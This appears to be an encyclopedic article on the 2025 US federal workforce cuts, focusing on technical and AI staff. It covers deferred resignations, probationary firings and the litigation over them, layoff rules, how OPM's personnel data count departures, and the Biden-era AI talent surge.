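# Cuts to United States federal technical and AI capacity in 2025

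## The federal technical workforce before 2025 and how the cuts were made

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal civilian workforce by about a tenth. *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (DeSilver, 2026) reports a net reduction of nearly 238,000 people. The government lost roughly 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications employees that year. It also closed or converted its central technology teams, renamed its AI Safety Institute and changed the institute's mission.

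Most federal technologists keep systems running, including those for tax filings, census surveys and veterans' health records. Others advise agencies on what software to buy or build, write technical standards, test AI models, or help investigators work out what a company's software does with customers' data. For counting purposes, a technical specialist is a federal employee in one of five job series: IT management (2210), computer science (1550), computer engineering (0854), data science (1560) or telecommunications (0391). This excludes people who do technical work under other titles, such as physicists in a standards laboratory.

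Several specialist units did work that extended beyond their own agencies. President Obama created the US Digital Service in 2014, after the troubled launch of the HealthCare.gov insurance website, to repair the government's public-facing services. It had about 220 staff in 2024, on terms of one to four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) Executive Order* (2025). The technology consultancy 18F, inside the General Services Administration (GSA), charged other agencies to build websites for them and teach them software development. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes measurement and technical standards. Its AI Safety Institute tested frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends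 civilian federal networks and advises the operators of power grids, pipelines and other infrastructure. Small groups of technologists at enforcement agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau helped investigate companies.

### Weaknesses that predate 2025

Federal IT was in poor shape before the 2025 staff cuts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had kept it on its list of high-risk areas since 2015. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025), published three days after Trump took office, again found that projects too often fail, run late or over budget, and contribute little. Agencies had not yet carried out 463 of the 1,881 recommendations GAO had made on the subject since 2010.

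Much of the trouble comes from the age of the systems. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 percent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identified the 11 systems most in need of replacement, which were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. The Treasury's two ran on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing only three of the ten critical systems that GAO had singled out in 2019.

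Agencies also struggled to staff technical jobs. They took months to fill a position, paid experienced engineers less than the large technology companies did, and brought in few young people. In 2007 the government had 1.8 IT management specialists aged 60 or over for each one under 30, and by 2017 it had 4.5, according to Nextgov's *The Government's Struggle to Hire Young Tech Talent* (2017). The Partnership for Public Service's *3 percent of government tech workers are under 30* (2018) counted 84,097 "tech specialists" by its own definition. Both counts are old, but the Trump administration made the same complaint about the workforce as a whole. In *Making Government Cool Again* (2025), Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, put the share of federal employees under 30 at roughly 7 percent, against about 22 percent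 outside government. He wrote in December 2025, after most of the year's departures.

In 2023 and 2024, the Biden administration sought to hire AI specialists across agencies through its AI talent surge. These recruits were among the government's newest employees, so they had some of the weakest job protection.

### Four routes out

On January 28, 2025, OPM emailed more than two million employees a new offer, deferred resignation, under the subject line "Fork in the Road". Under the terms in OPM's *Original Email to Employees* (2025), employees who replied "Resign" would keep full pay and benefits until September 30 and no longer have to come to the office. Their agencies could reassign their work and grant them paid leave for the remaining months. Participation was voluntary, but OPM excluded the military, the Postal Service, and immigration enforcement and national security posts, and agencies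 could exclude others. Employees could move their resignation date earlier but not later. OPM told those who stayed that it could not give "full assurance regarding the certainty of your position or agency".

Agencies could also use two older incentives alongside the deferred resignation offer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Workforce Downsizing* (2025). With OPM's approval, they could let employees retire early, at 50 with 20 years of service or at any age with 25. They could also pay buyouts of up to $25,000. Employees who took deferred resignation stopped working within weeks but stayed on the payroll for months, which distorts any headcount taken in between. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that 23 large agencies had approved 143,904 deferred resignations by the end of June 2025, but only 593 of those employees had formally left by then.

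Agencies can fire probationary employees much faster. New employees serve a trial period, which is generally one year in the competitive service and two in the excepted service. The competitive service covers most ordinary civil service jobs. The excepted service has its own hiring rules and included most of the Digital Service. Newly promoted supervisors also serve a trial period. During this period, the agency can dismiss employees without the notice and appeal rights that others have. The Congressional Research Service's *OPM v. AFGE and Related Litigation* (2025) lists narrow exceptions: employees may appeal if they were fired over party politics or marital status, or if the agency broke its own procedures. Before 2025, agencies had to base the decision on performance and conduct.

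Dismissing probationary employees was attractive because it was fast. On Friday, February 14, OPM asked agencies to separate, by the end of the following Monday, probationary employees they had not identified as "mission-critical." Who made the decisions was disputed in court. OPM (2025) later told agencies that the decisions had always been theirs. In September, a federal judge ruled that OPM had no authority to direct the firings, and the government has appealed.

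A reduction in force (RIF), the formal federal layoff, is at the other extreme. The agency decides which positions to abolish, and it must have an organizational reason, such as a reorganization or a shortage of money, rather than a complaint about an individual. The Congressional Research Service's *Reductions in Force (RIFs)* (2025) sets out the steps that applied in 2025:

1. The agency draws a "competitive area", meaning a part of the organization in a particular place, and groups interchangeable jobs within it.
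2. It ranks the people in each group by type of appointment, veteran status and length of service, with extra credit for good performance ratings.
3. It releases the lowest-ranked first. Some of them can "bump" a lower-ranked colleague from another job, or "retreat" into one held by somebody with less service.
4. It gives 60 days' notice, or at least 30 if OPM agrees to a shorter period. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases.

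Before any of this, the agency has to write a justification and an action plan, check its personnel records and deal with the unions (Federal News Network, *RIFs are a complicated, time-consuming process for agencies, experts say*, 2025). The ranking protects a senior engineer only if some jobs in the competitive area survive, so seniority doesn't help if the agency defines the area as a single team and abolishes the whole team.

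Formal layoffs were rare at first. GAO counted 358 among 134,122 separations (departures of any kind) from January to June 2025, a period in which a federal court had paused large layoffs at 22 agencies. The Supreme Court later lifted that pause. In *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*, Kupor (2026) informed agencies of new layoff rules under which performance ranks ahead of length of service and appeals go to OPM. The rules apply to notices issued from September 2, 2026.

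The last route is attrition, in which the government does not replace people who resign or retire. Job protections do not apply because nobody is dismissed. The president froze hiring, and the OPM director could grant exemptions. According to DeSilver, 192,562 people left federal employment in 2024, about 8 percent of the workforce, and agencies hired 263,433. At that rate of turnover, a complete halt to hiring would shrink the workforce by about 8 percent in a year, and one hire for every four departures would shrink it by about 6 percent. Attrition is slow and untargeted, since vacancies open wherever people happen to leave.

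### The sequence in 2025

- January 20: Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after his "Department of Government Efficiency", and put its head under the White House chief of staff. His order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025) in the Federal Register, also required a DOGE team of at least four people in every agency. On the same day he stopped most civilian hiring with a memorandum that the government printed as the Federal Register's *Hiring Freeze* (2025). OPM's acting director, Ezell (2025), in *Guidance on Probationary Periods, Administrative Leave and Details*, gave agencies four days to list their probationary employees.
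- January 28: OPM sent the deferred resignation offer.
- February 11: Trump told agencies to prepare "large-scale" layoffs and, once the freeze ended, to hire no more than one person for every four who left. The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025), put functions that no law requires at the front of the line. That test exposed teams such as 18F, which GSA rather than Congress had created. The order also gave DOGE team leads a say over which vacancies to fill, subject to the agency head's override.
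- Mid-February: agencies fired probationary employees in large numbers. Judges in California and Maryland ordered reinstatements in March, and higher courts suspended those orders on April 8 and 9.
- April: a second deferred resignation offer opened. On April 24 Trump allowed agencies to weigh their own needs and goals, as well as performance, in deciding whether to keep a probationary employee, and required them to certify each one they kept. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) describes the change.
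- September 30: most of the roughly 154,000 people who had taken deferred resignation left the payroll, with the rest to follow by the end of the year.
- October 10: ten days into a government shutdown, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced a new round of layoffs. No administration had carried out a RIF during a lapse in funding before, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Reductions in force during the government shutdown* (2025).

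### The administration's reasons and the first objections

The administration argued that the government was too big and cost too much. A fact sheet issued with the February order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Works to Remake America’s Federal Workforce* (2025), cited more than 2.4 million civilian employees outside the Postal Service and nearly $300 billion in annual compensation. It added that the Federal Register listed over 400 agencies, that nobody knew the exact number, and that agencies should look for parts to merge or eliminate. Headcount had grown from 2.09 million in December 2016 to 2.31 million in December 2024. DOGE's stated purpose was modernization, and GAO's long record of failed projects gave some support to that aim. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Formally Establishes U.S. DOGE Service with IT Modernization Initiative* (2025) noted that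 the founding order dealt with software and did not mention government-wide cost-cutting. OPM told Burleigh (2025), in *America will see its largest mass resignation in history*, that deferred resignation would save about $28 billion a year and had given staff a "dignified and generous departure".

Critics saw the resignation offer, which OPM considered generous, as pressure to leave. The National Treasury Employees Union, NTEU (2025), warned members on the day of the email that it was designed to "entice or scare" them into resigning. Bednar (2025), in *Breaking Down OPM’s ‘Fork in the Road’ Email to Federal Workers*, pointed out that government personnel policies, unlike a private company's, are legally binding. Unions and governance experts predicted a damaging loss of institutional expertise, according to Reuters' *U.S. government faces brain drain as 154,000 federal workers exit this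 week* (2025). A Transportation Department employee whom Burleigh quoted expected many gaps in teams, with "no planning for which ones". The cuts also disproportionately affected employees with under two years' service, who went from 16.2 to 10.3 percent of the workforce during 2025. This deepened the shortage of new talent that Kupor deplored. Critics also disputed the savings. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, estimated that the government had spent between $11.1 billion and $15.1 billion on paying people not to work.

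The two sums are compatible because the paid leave was a one-time cost, while OPM's saving recurs each year. Neither includes the value of the work the departing staff had been doing. Evidence on the lost work and what replaced it comes from personnel data, court files, budget and staffing records, audits, trials of AI tools, hiring records and the units' published work.

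## What personnel data show about how many technical specialists left

Between January 20 and December 31, 2025, 19,519 technical specialists left the federal government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year*. The net loss was 17,228, so agencies hired about 2,290 people into the five job series, or one for every 8.5 who left. Trump's February order had allowed one hire for every four departures. For the government as a whole, DeSilver's figures work out to about one hire for every three departures.

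### How OPM compiles its records

These counts come from one OPM database, Enterprise Human Resources Integration. Personnel offices log hires, promotions, resignations and retirements in their own systems. Agencies then send OPM a headcount every month and a file of personnel actions every two weeks. According to OPM's *Data Sources*, they have five business days after the end of the month to submit, and OPM publishes the results about a month later. Each record includes the job series, so analysts can identify which departing employees were IT managers or data scientists.

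Until January 2026, OPM published workforce data on a website called FedScope, often six months or more late. OPM updates the replacement site monthly, but has dropped data on gender, race, ethnicity and disability from it to comply with executive orders and memos.

The database covers about 96 percent of civilian executive branch employees outside the Postal Service, according to OPM's *Federal Employment Reports*. It leaves out the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies, as well as the State Department's foreign service. It also leaves out most of the Executive Office of the President, so the 19,519 probably excludes people who left the DOGE Service.

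OPM also blanks out fields in sensitive records. DeSilver found that nearly half of the December 2025 records have no job location or pay. Missing fields can distort even a simple count. The Energy Department had 116 physical scientists with less than a year's service in 2024 and apparently only 12 in 2025. But Zhang (2026) points out in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* that OPM had hidden the length of service of more than 200 Energy employees, so the true 2025 number could be much higher.

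Paid leave distorts the data more, because OPM counts people on leave pending resignation, retirement or release as current employees. In March 2025, two months into the cuts, the official headcount was just 1.0 percent lower than in September 2024. It still included almost everyone at the US Agency for International Development, which the administration was closing, as the Partnership for Public Service noted in *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE*.

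GAO recorded 17,999 NASA employees in December 2024 and 17,996 in June 2025, although NASA had approved 878 people for deferred resignation by then. OPM's data through December 2025 showed that NASA had lost 12 percent of its staff since Trump took office. The next monthly update, which added January 2026, raised that figure to 24 percent. Zhang reports that 95 percent of the additional departures were deferred resignations.

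The count of technical specialists who left is best read as a minimum, because it stops on December 31 and so misses anyone whose paid leave ended in January, as well as records that agencies sent late.

Later releases have also had gaps. OPM's *Release Notes* (2026) list about 83,000 Defense Department records missing from the first version of the June 2026 data, and OPM did not finish restoring the headcount until October. The first version therefore showed a fall in Defense staffing that had not happened. *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website* (Heckman, 2026) reports that on December 1, OPM took two dashboards offline as a precaution while it reviewed the underlying data and how much of it the public could see.

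### Routes and departments

MeriTalk broke down a narrower count, covering only IT management and telecommunications, by how people left.

| Route | People | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred resignation | 8,910 | 52% |
| Formal layoff | 435 | 3% |
| All other departures | 7,729 | 45% |
| Total | 17,074 | 100% |

The last group includes ordinary resignations, retirements, and firings of probationary employees. Deferred resignation was more common here than elsewhere. Across the government, it accounted for about 40 percent of departures among permanent staff, according to *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad 2026), an analysis of OPM's monthly files.

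Nextgov/FCW put layoffs across all five series at about 450, which leaves about 15 for computer science, computer engineering and data science combined. Neither outlet lists data scientists separately, but subtracting one total from the other shows that 2,445 people left those three series, so no more than that number of data scientists left. DeSilver found 13,986 fewer IT managers at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, equal to about four fifths of the net loss of technical specialists.

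The Defense Department had the most deferred resignations in IT and telecommunications, with 3,357. That is roughly proportional to its share of federal civilian employees, which is about a third. The Treasury had 1,462, or 16 percent of the total, although it employed only about 5 percent of the federal workforce. Agriculture had 643 and Veterans Affairs 600.

Health and Human Services laid off 150 IT and telecommunications staff, more than a third of the total, after a restructuring in April that centralized its IT employees. The State Department laid off 82, GSA 46 and the Education Department 45. Of these four, only GSA, which had about 13,400 employees, was also among the six departments and agencies that lost the most IT managers by any route. The other five were Defense, Treasury, Agriculture, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, each of which had more than 90,000 employees.

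### How large a share of technical staff left

Neither Nextgov/FCW nor MeriTalk gives the number of technical specialists at the start of 2025, so the rate of loss can only be estimated. A net loss of 17,228 would be 20 percent of the 84,097 specialists that the Partnership for Public Service counted in 2018, using its own definition. It would be 14 percent if the workforce had grown to 120,000 by the end of 2024.

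The technical workforce very probably shrank faster than the government as a whole, which lost 10.3 percent of its staff. This is true unless the technical workforce started with more than about 167,000 people, twice the 2018 count. It is less certain that technical specialists also had a higher departure rate than other employees. They made up 5.5 percent of departures, so their rate was higher only if they numbered fewer than about 128,000.

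Many of these people would have left anyway. DeSilver found that separations across the government rose 80.8 percent from 2024 to 2025. If technical specialists followed the same pattern, about 10,800 would have left in a year like 2024, and the other 8,700 or so departures were additional. The second figure may be too low. Haddad excluded temporary staff, who come and go every year, and found that more than twice the usual number of permanent employees left. On that basis, at least 9,800 of the specialists' departures would be additional.

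The hiring freeze accounted for about half of the net loss of 17,228 people. Departures beyond those of an ordinary year accounted for 8,700. The other 8,500 or so were people who would have left in an ordinary year and whom agencies did not replace.

Some of the excess departures were people retiring earlier than they otherwise would have. Haddad found that retirements were a little below normal in 2026, partly because so many eligible people had already left. The government lost a year or two of an experienced person's work with each of these early retirements, but it might lose decades of work when a younger engineer resigns.

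### Why the government-wide totals differ

Published totals for federal departures in 2025 range from 317,000 to 378,000. The lowest comes from a breakdown Kupor released in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) called it the most detailed official accounting yet. The magazine *Science* put the total at 335,192, according to beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*.

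| Departures | Source | Period and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| About 317,000 | Bloomberg Government | Kupor's total for 2025, given three weeks before the year ended |
| 335,192 | beSpacific | *Science*'s count, from records running to November 2025 |
| 348,219 | DeSilver | Calendar year 2025, without transfers to federal jobs outside OPM's public data |
| 352,285 | Nextgov/FCW | OPM's total from January 20 to December 31, 2025 |
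| 377,722 | GAO | 22 large agencies to January 10, 2026, including transfers between agencies |

The counts differ partly because they have different cutoff dates, but more because they treat transfers differently. GAO counts an engineer's move from the Treasury to NASA as a separation, even though the engineer still works for the government. Whether a count includes temporary staff probably matters too. Haddad also arrives at about 317,000, from much later data, by counting only permanent employees.

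Whether the administration met its target of four departures for each hire depends on which count is used. Kupor said in November 2025 that it had exceeded the target. OPM counted 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*, or 4.7 departures per hire. Haddad's figures for permanent staff give 3.9, and DeSilver's and GAO's figures each give about 3.

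Estimates of deferred resignations have also varied. In December 2025, FEDmanager reported about 154,000 and TribLive about 144,000. E&E News' *Trump admin details enviro agency exodus* reported about 136,800 departures under the program by the end of January 2026. OPM's latest count is 141,084. Not all approved resignations took effect. Agencies told GAO that some employees changed their minds and others left by another route, such as early retirement. Agencies also canceled some approvals to avoid critical vacancies.

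The government lost a net 258,108 employees between Trump taking office and the end of September 2026, according to OPM's *Workforce Changes*. OPM's *Workforce Size & Composition* gives a headcount of 2,017,021, about 295,000 below December 2024, which is a larger drop than the net loss. OPM draws the two numbers from separate files, and about 10,000 Defense records are missing from the headcount.

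The decline has slowed. Haddad found that people left at about the usual rate from January to August 2026, while hiring remained about a quarter below normal. The permanent workforce shrank by roughly another 20,000.

Agencies have also refilled 20,600 of the jobs that people left through deferred resignation, according to an analysis covered in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). OPM disputed the findings and said that, by the same analysis, agencies had not replaced around 85 percent of those who left. The two figures are consistent, since 20,600 is about 15 percent of the program's departures.

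### Doctorates and age

Education is about the closest measure of expertise in OPM's records. *Science* used those records to count departures among people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health. It found that 10,109 had left, which was 14 percent of the doctorate holders employed in those fields at the end of 2024 but only 3 percent of all departures.

Departures were less selective than this contrast suggests. The same count recorded 335,192 departures, about 14.5 percent of the December 2024 workforce, so people with doctorates left at about the same rate as everyone else. The two groups differed in hiring. At 14 research agencies, 11 people with doctorates left for each one hired, a net loss of 4,224, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026), which reprinted part of the *Science* article.

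Losses were much heavier at some agencies than others. More than 1,100 people with doctorates left the National Institutes of Health, up from 421 the year before, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump*. The National Science Foundation had a net loss of 205, or 40 percent of its doctoral staff. Most people resigned or retired, and few were laid off. Some were academics whose temporary research posts the agencies had eliminated. The *Science* count uses records to November, so it also misses the people who left NASA and other agencies at the turn of the year.

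According to Zhang, the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell 12 percent in one year, after falling 8 percent between 1998 and 2024. NIST shrank by 17 percent.

The cuts also made the workforce older. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, told reporters that the share of federal employees under 30 fell from 8.9 to 7.9 percent. Based on DeSilver's headcounts, that means the number of employees under 30 fell by about a fifth, twice the rate for the whole workforce. DeSilver found that the share under 35 fell from 18 to 16.8 percent. These figures cover all occupations. Stier said that "young, tech-savvy" employees were disproportionately among those leaving, but the count of technical specialists is not broken down by age.

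### What a job series leaves out

A job series classifies a position and gives little information about the person in it. The IT management series includes both help-desk staff and engineers who know how a 40-year-old payment system works, and each counts as one departure in the total. Grade and length of service would help distinguish them. OPM collects both, but its redactions make such comparisons unreliable.

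AI specialists are even harder to identify, because none of the five series is specific to AI. Someone who evaluates AI models might be classified as a mathematician or general engineer, and so would not be counted among the 19,519. Conversely, most IT managers do not work on AI. The total therefore does not show how many AI specialists the government lost.

Congress tried to solve a similar problem for cybersecurity with a 2015 law that required agencies to assign a code to every position involving IT or cybersecurity work, whatever its job series. In 2023, OPM built a dashboard from those codes so that agencies could see the cyber workforce as a whole. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports that OPM was not using the dashboard, and neither were five of the six agencies that auditors asked about it.

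Contractors do not appear in OPM's data either. An agency that lost ten database administrators would show a loss of ten whether it replaced them with ten contractors or ended its IT contracts as well, though the second choice would leave it with far less capacity.

Kupor has argued that headcount is the wrong measure. MeriTalk quoted him as saying the aim should be to reduce "the total dollar expense of service delivery, rather than the actual count of employees". When Nextgov/FCW asked Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, whether it had been a mistake to let so many technologists go, he acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" but said there had been no major system disruptions. Personnel data cannot confirm or refute his claim about major disruptions, since they record who left and not how well the systems ran afterwards.

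### Whether people left voluntarily

Kupor wrote that headlines about "mass firing" were incomplete and that 92 percent of the 317,000 departures were voluntary. By his count, agencies fired or laid off about 24,000 people. Another 21,000 took early retirement or buyouts, and 129,000 left through what OPM called routine attrition. Most of the rest took deferred resignation.

The records support Kupor on formal layoffs. GAO found 6,331 at 22 agencies, less than 2 percent of departures. Haddad found about 9,600 among permanent staff across the government, or about 3 percent. Both numbers are well below the 17,000 layoffs in Kupor's breakdown.

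Firings are harder to count. In the March 2025 data, OPM moved dismissals for performance or misconduct into a category called "other separations", which also includes deaths. The Partnership for Public Service objected that DOGE had used this kind of dismissal to fire probationary employees, and that the change would make such firings harder to track. Haddad could not isolate these firings.

GAO asked agencies directly, and they reported 6,697 dismissals of probationary employees and 39,848 other terminations and removals. Together with layoffs, these make up 14 percent of GAO's total, compared with 8 percent in Kupor's account. GAO's figure includes people whose temporary appointments had expired, so it overstates how many were forced out.

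The sharpest disagreement is over whether deferred resignations were voluntary. An OPM spokesperson, McLaurine Pinover, told Government Executive (*OPM says 92% of fed departures this year were voluntary*, 2025) that the program was "fully voluntary, full stop" and that hundreds of thousands of workers had left on their own terms, with generous benefits. Former employees disputed this. One from the Agriculture Department said managers had told staff they would face a layoff or relocation if they did not accept, an account supported by colleagues and internal messages. Employees there had a week to decide and received as many as 20 emails urging them to take the offer. When the employee later asked to withdraw the resignation, the office refused.

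Joshua Hughes, who worked in the Enterprise Case Management Office at the Internal Revenue Service, accepted the offer to leave after hearing that his office would soon be dissolved. The office still exists, but it has few staff and vacant leadership posts. Others were glad of the offer, including a refugee officer who had planned to retire within a year or two and took the money to leave early. These accounts come from people who chose to speak to a reporter, so they cannot show how common either experience was.

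Both sides can be right because they define "voluntary" differently. OPM calls a departure voluntary if the employee signed a resignation. The former employees say their departures were not voluntary because they would have stayed if nobody had threatened their jobs. Personnel codes record only the signed resignation, so someone who resigns because a manager says the office is closing gets the same code as someone who was about to retire. GAO has a category for people who resigned or retired to avoid dismissal or demotion, but agencies put only 2,235 people in it.

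The share of departing federal IT and telecommunications staff who were forced out depends almost entirely on how one classifies deferred resignation. It is less than 3 percent if only layoffs count, and 55 percent if everyone who accepted deferred resignation is included. The true figure lies between the two and depends on what people would have done without the offer and the threat of layoffs. Researchers have begun to ask them through a questionnaire, which IFPTE, a union of professional and technical employees, publicized in *2026 Federal Employee Exit Survey* (2026).

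## What court records show about the probationary firings and the 2024 AI hires

In early 2025, agencies fired 25,406 probationary employees in less than a month. OPM's personnel data do not list these firings separately. Court records give more detail because the government had to hand over emails between OPM and the agencies, and officials gave sworn statements. The people at risk of being fired included AI specialists whom the Biden administration had recruited over the previous 15 months.

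### The AI talent surge

President Biden started the AI talent surge with his October 30, 2023, executive order on AI. The recruits were to build AI tools for agencies, write and enforce rules on AI, and oversee federal research. By March 31, 2024, the government had hired at least 172 people, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

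| Employer or program | Length of appointment | AI hires to March 31, 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agencies | Permanent, or up to four years | 150+ | No figure |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | One year | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | Two years, then a permanent job | 0 | 52 |
| Digital Service | One to four years | 1 | 7 |

By mid-2024 the White House had counted more than 200 AI hires and expected to reach 500 by the end of September 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far through governmentwide 'talent surge'*. The Defense Department separately planned to hire more than 9,000 people by fiscal year 2025.

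Agencies reported their own numbers. They counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included lawyers, economists, product managers and recruiters as well as people who build AI models. Some of these hires would not count as technical specialists under the five job series.

OPM gave agencies direct-hire authority for six occupations, including IT specialist, computer scientist and data scientist, which let them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates. Agencies used it for about 30 percent of their AI job announcements. The Department of Homeland Security used it to hire for its AI Corps, a planned team of 50 technologists whose work would include border security, cyber defense and combating child sexual exploitation. OPM also let agencies make excepted-service appointments of up to four years to carry out Biden's order. OPM (2024) added guidance on how to classify AI jobs and assess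 applicants.

Recruits joined faster, but they still had to serve the normal trial period. This was usually one year for direct hires, who join the competitive service, and two years for recruits in the excepted service. Excepted-service recruits hired at any point in the surge were still in their trial period in February 2025. Trump had also revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, which may have made it harder for managers to argue that a job created to carry it out was critical.

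### OPM's instructions

On January 20, Ezell asked agencies to list their probationary employees and decide promptly whether to keep them. He pointed out that agencies could fire these employees without triggering appeal rights, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) quoted that line in an April injunction.

Judge William Alsup heard the main case in San Francisco. According to his *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), OPM then wanted updated lists, as often as once a day, of whom each agency had fired and whom it planned to keep. An agency that wanted to keep someone had to explain why.

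The National Transportation Safety Board decided on January 24 to keep all 20 of its probationary employees. On February 5 its chair wrote to OPM again, explaining that 19 of them were investigating three disasters, including the midair collision near Reagan National Airport. Noah Peters, an adviser at OPM, then agreed to exempt them. The Justice Department also asked OPM for exemptions and kept all 10,468 of its probationary employees.

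National Science Foundation officials told staff that they had chosen to keep all their probationary employees, but OPM then ordered them, late on Friday, February 14, to fire all but a few. The officials said "There's no negotiation" when asked whether the foundation had tried to reduce the number.

On February 12, OPM sent agencies a template letter telling each recipient that the decision was "based on your performance". OPM told agencies to cite poor performance or conduct, even if no earlier review had mentioned any. Yet when the Justice Department and the safety board asked for exemptions, they wrote only about how important the jobs were. Alsup found no mention in the government's files of poor performance by any of the people fired.

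The Internal Revenue Service fired about 7,300 people with letters that suggested poor performance. Its inspector general found that 99.5 percent of them had a rating of at least "fully successful" or no rating, and that 43 had a lower rating, according to Nextgov's *The Trump administration is considering notifying probationary employees they were fired for cause, actually* (2025).

### Reinstatements and second firings

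Unions, nonprofit groups and the state of Washington sued on February 19. Judge Alsup temporarily blocked the firings on February 27. OPM reissued its January memo on March 4, adding that agencies made the final decisions. On March 13, Alsup ordered six agencies to reinstate staff. The order covered more than 15,000 people, according to Law360's running summary of the case. A judge in Maryland, where 19 states and the District of Columbia had sued, ordered reinstatement at 20 agencies.

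Agencies put many of the fired employees on paid leave instead of returning them to work. Alsup said on March 17 that this did not comply with his order. The government replied the next day that leave was a step toward reinstating them. Zhang found that some employees at science agencies did not return to work until months later, a few as late as December.

The Supreme Court suspended Alsup's order on April 8. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals voted two to one the next day to lift the Maryland order, as Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers once again* (2025) reports. Neither court decided whether the firings were legal. According to The Hill's *Appeals court frees Trump administration to resume probationary employee firings*, both doubted that the challengers had standing, meaning an injury that entitled them to sue. Alsup, however,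 later wrote that the Supreme Court had given no jurisdictional reason for suspending his order.

Agencies could now fire the same people again, but most did not. By August 2025 most of the fired employees had been rehired and were still in their jobs, according to Defense One (2025). This probably explains why GAO later counted only 6,697 dismissals of probationary employees.

The departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Housing and Urban Development fired their probationary workers again. Rosenthal and Schwartz (2026), two lawyers for the workers, report in *MSPB update* that in May, Health and Human Services dismissed at least 1,600 people for the second time. At Commerce, about 50 people completed their probation between the first firing on February 27 and the second on April 10. The lawyers argued that the department could no longer dismiss them without due process, and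 it soon offered them their jobs back.

### The September 2025 ruling

On September 12, 2025, Alsup ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully. Congress lets each agency head hire and fire the agency's own staff. OPM's director can recommend dismissal policies but cannot order other agencies to dismiss anyone, with a narrow exception for people unsuitable for federal employment. Alsup also found it arbitrary to cite performance in more than 25,000 cases without considering how any of the employees had performed.

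The government argued that OPM had only given guidance, as it had in 2023, when it advised managers to make a deliberate decision about each new employee before the trial period ended. It said agencies had made their own choices, and cited the Justice Department's decision to keep everyone as proof. Perhaps its best evidence was an email in which Peters wrote that agencies were "responsible for exempting whomever they want".

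Alsup was not persuaded. The 2023 guidance set no deadline for firing people and did not require agencies to justify keeping them. He read Peters's email as referring only to categories that OPM had already suggested exempting, such as disabled veterans. He also found that a government lawyer had added words to the quotation from the email.

The emails are strong evidence that OPM set deadlines and ruled on requests for exemptions. They are weaker evidence of how often it overruled an agency because, as Alsup complained, the government left refusals out of the files it gave the court. That part of the case depends on statements by officials at the National Science Foundation and the Internal Revenue Service.

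Alsup did not order agencies to reinstate the fired employees, because he expected the Supreme Court to overturn any such order and thought too much time had passed. Many of the employees had found other work, and many of their posts no longer existed. He told agencies to correct their personnel files and to write to each person confirming that performance was not the reason for the firing. An agency could avoid this only by swearing that it had assessed the person individually. The order did not cover NASA, the State Department or the White House budget office, because the unions had not shown that any of their members had been fired there. Agencies remained free to fire probationary employees if they made the decision themselves and followed the law.

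### The appeals

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argued that OPM had acted within its authority, that the district court had no jurisdiction, and that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. It said that Congress had created a separate system for federal employment disputes, including the Merit Systems Protection Board, and that the unions had to use it.

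Alsup had rejected this argument because the case was about OPM's instruction to the whole government, not individual dismissals. He added that the board could not issue final decisions at the time because Trump had fired its chair, leaving it without a quorum. The Washington Examiner's *Appeals court skeptical of unions’ effort to reverse Trump federal worker firings* describes a hearing where the appeals judges seemed more receptive. One of them, Judge VanDyke, pointed out that the agencies had carried out the firings, raising the question of whether the unions had sued the right party.

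The Fourth Circuit held, again by two votes to one, that the states had no standing, and it told the lower court to dismiss their suit, as CBS News' *Appeals court rejects states' challenge to mass firings of probationary workers* reports.

Lawyers for the fired employees have also filed class appeals with the Merit Systems Protection Board against 20 agencies, including GSA, Commerce and the Digital Service, according to Cohen Milstein's *Probationary Federal Employees Appeals*. Probationary employees can rarely appeal a dismissal, so the lawyers argue that these firings were really layoffs, which would have required agencies to follow the layoff rules on notice and ranking.

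In the first decision, an administrative judge ruled against the fired Homeland Security workers, finding that the board could not hear their case as a layoff appeal because the department had not followed layoff procedures. The Interior Department's former employees also lost on jurisdiction, according to Doubleday (2026), in *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*.

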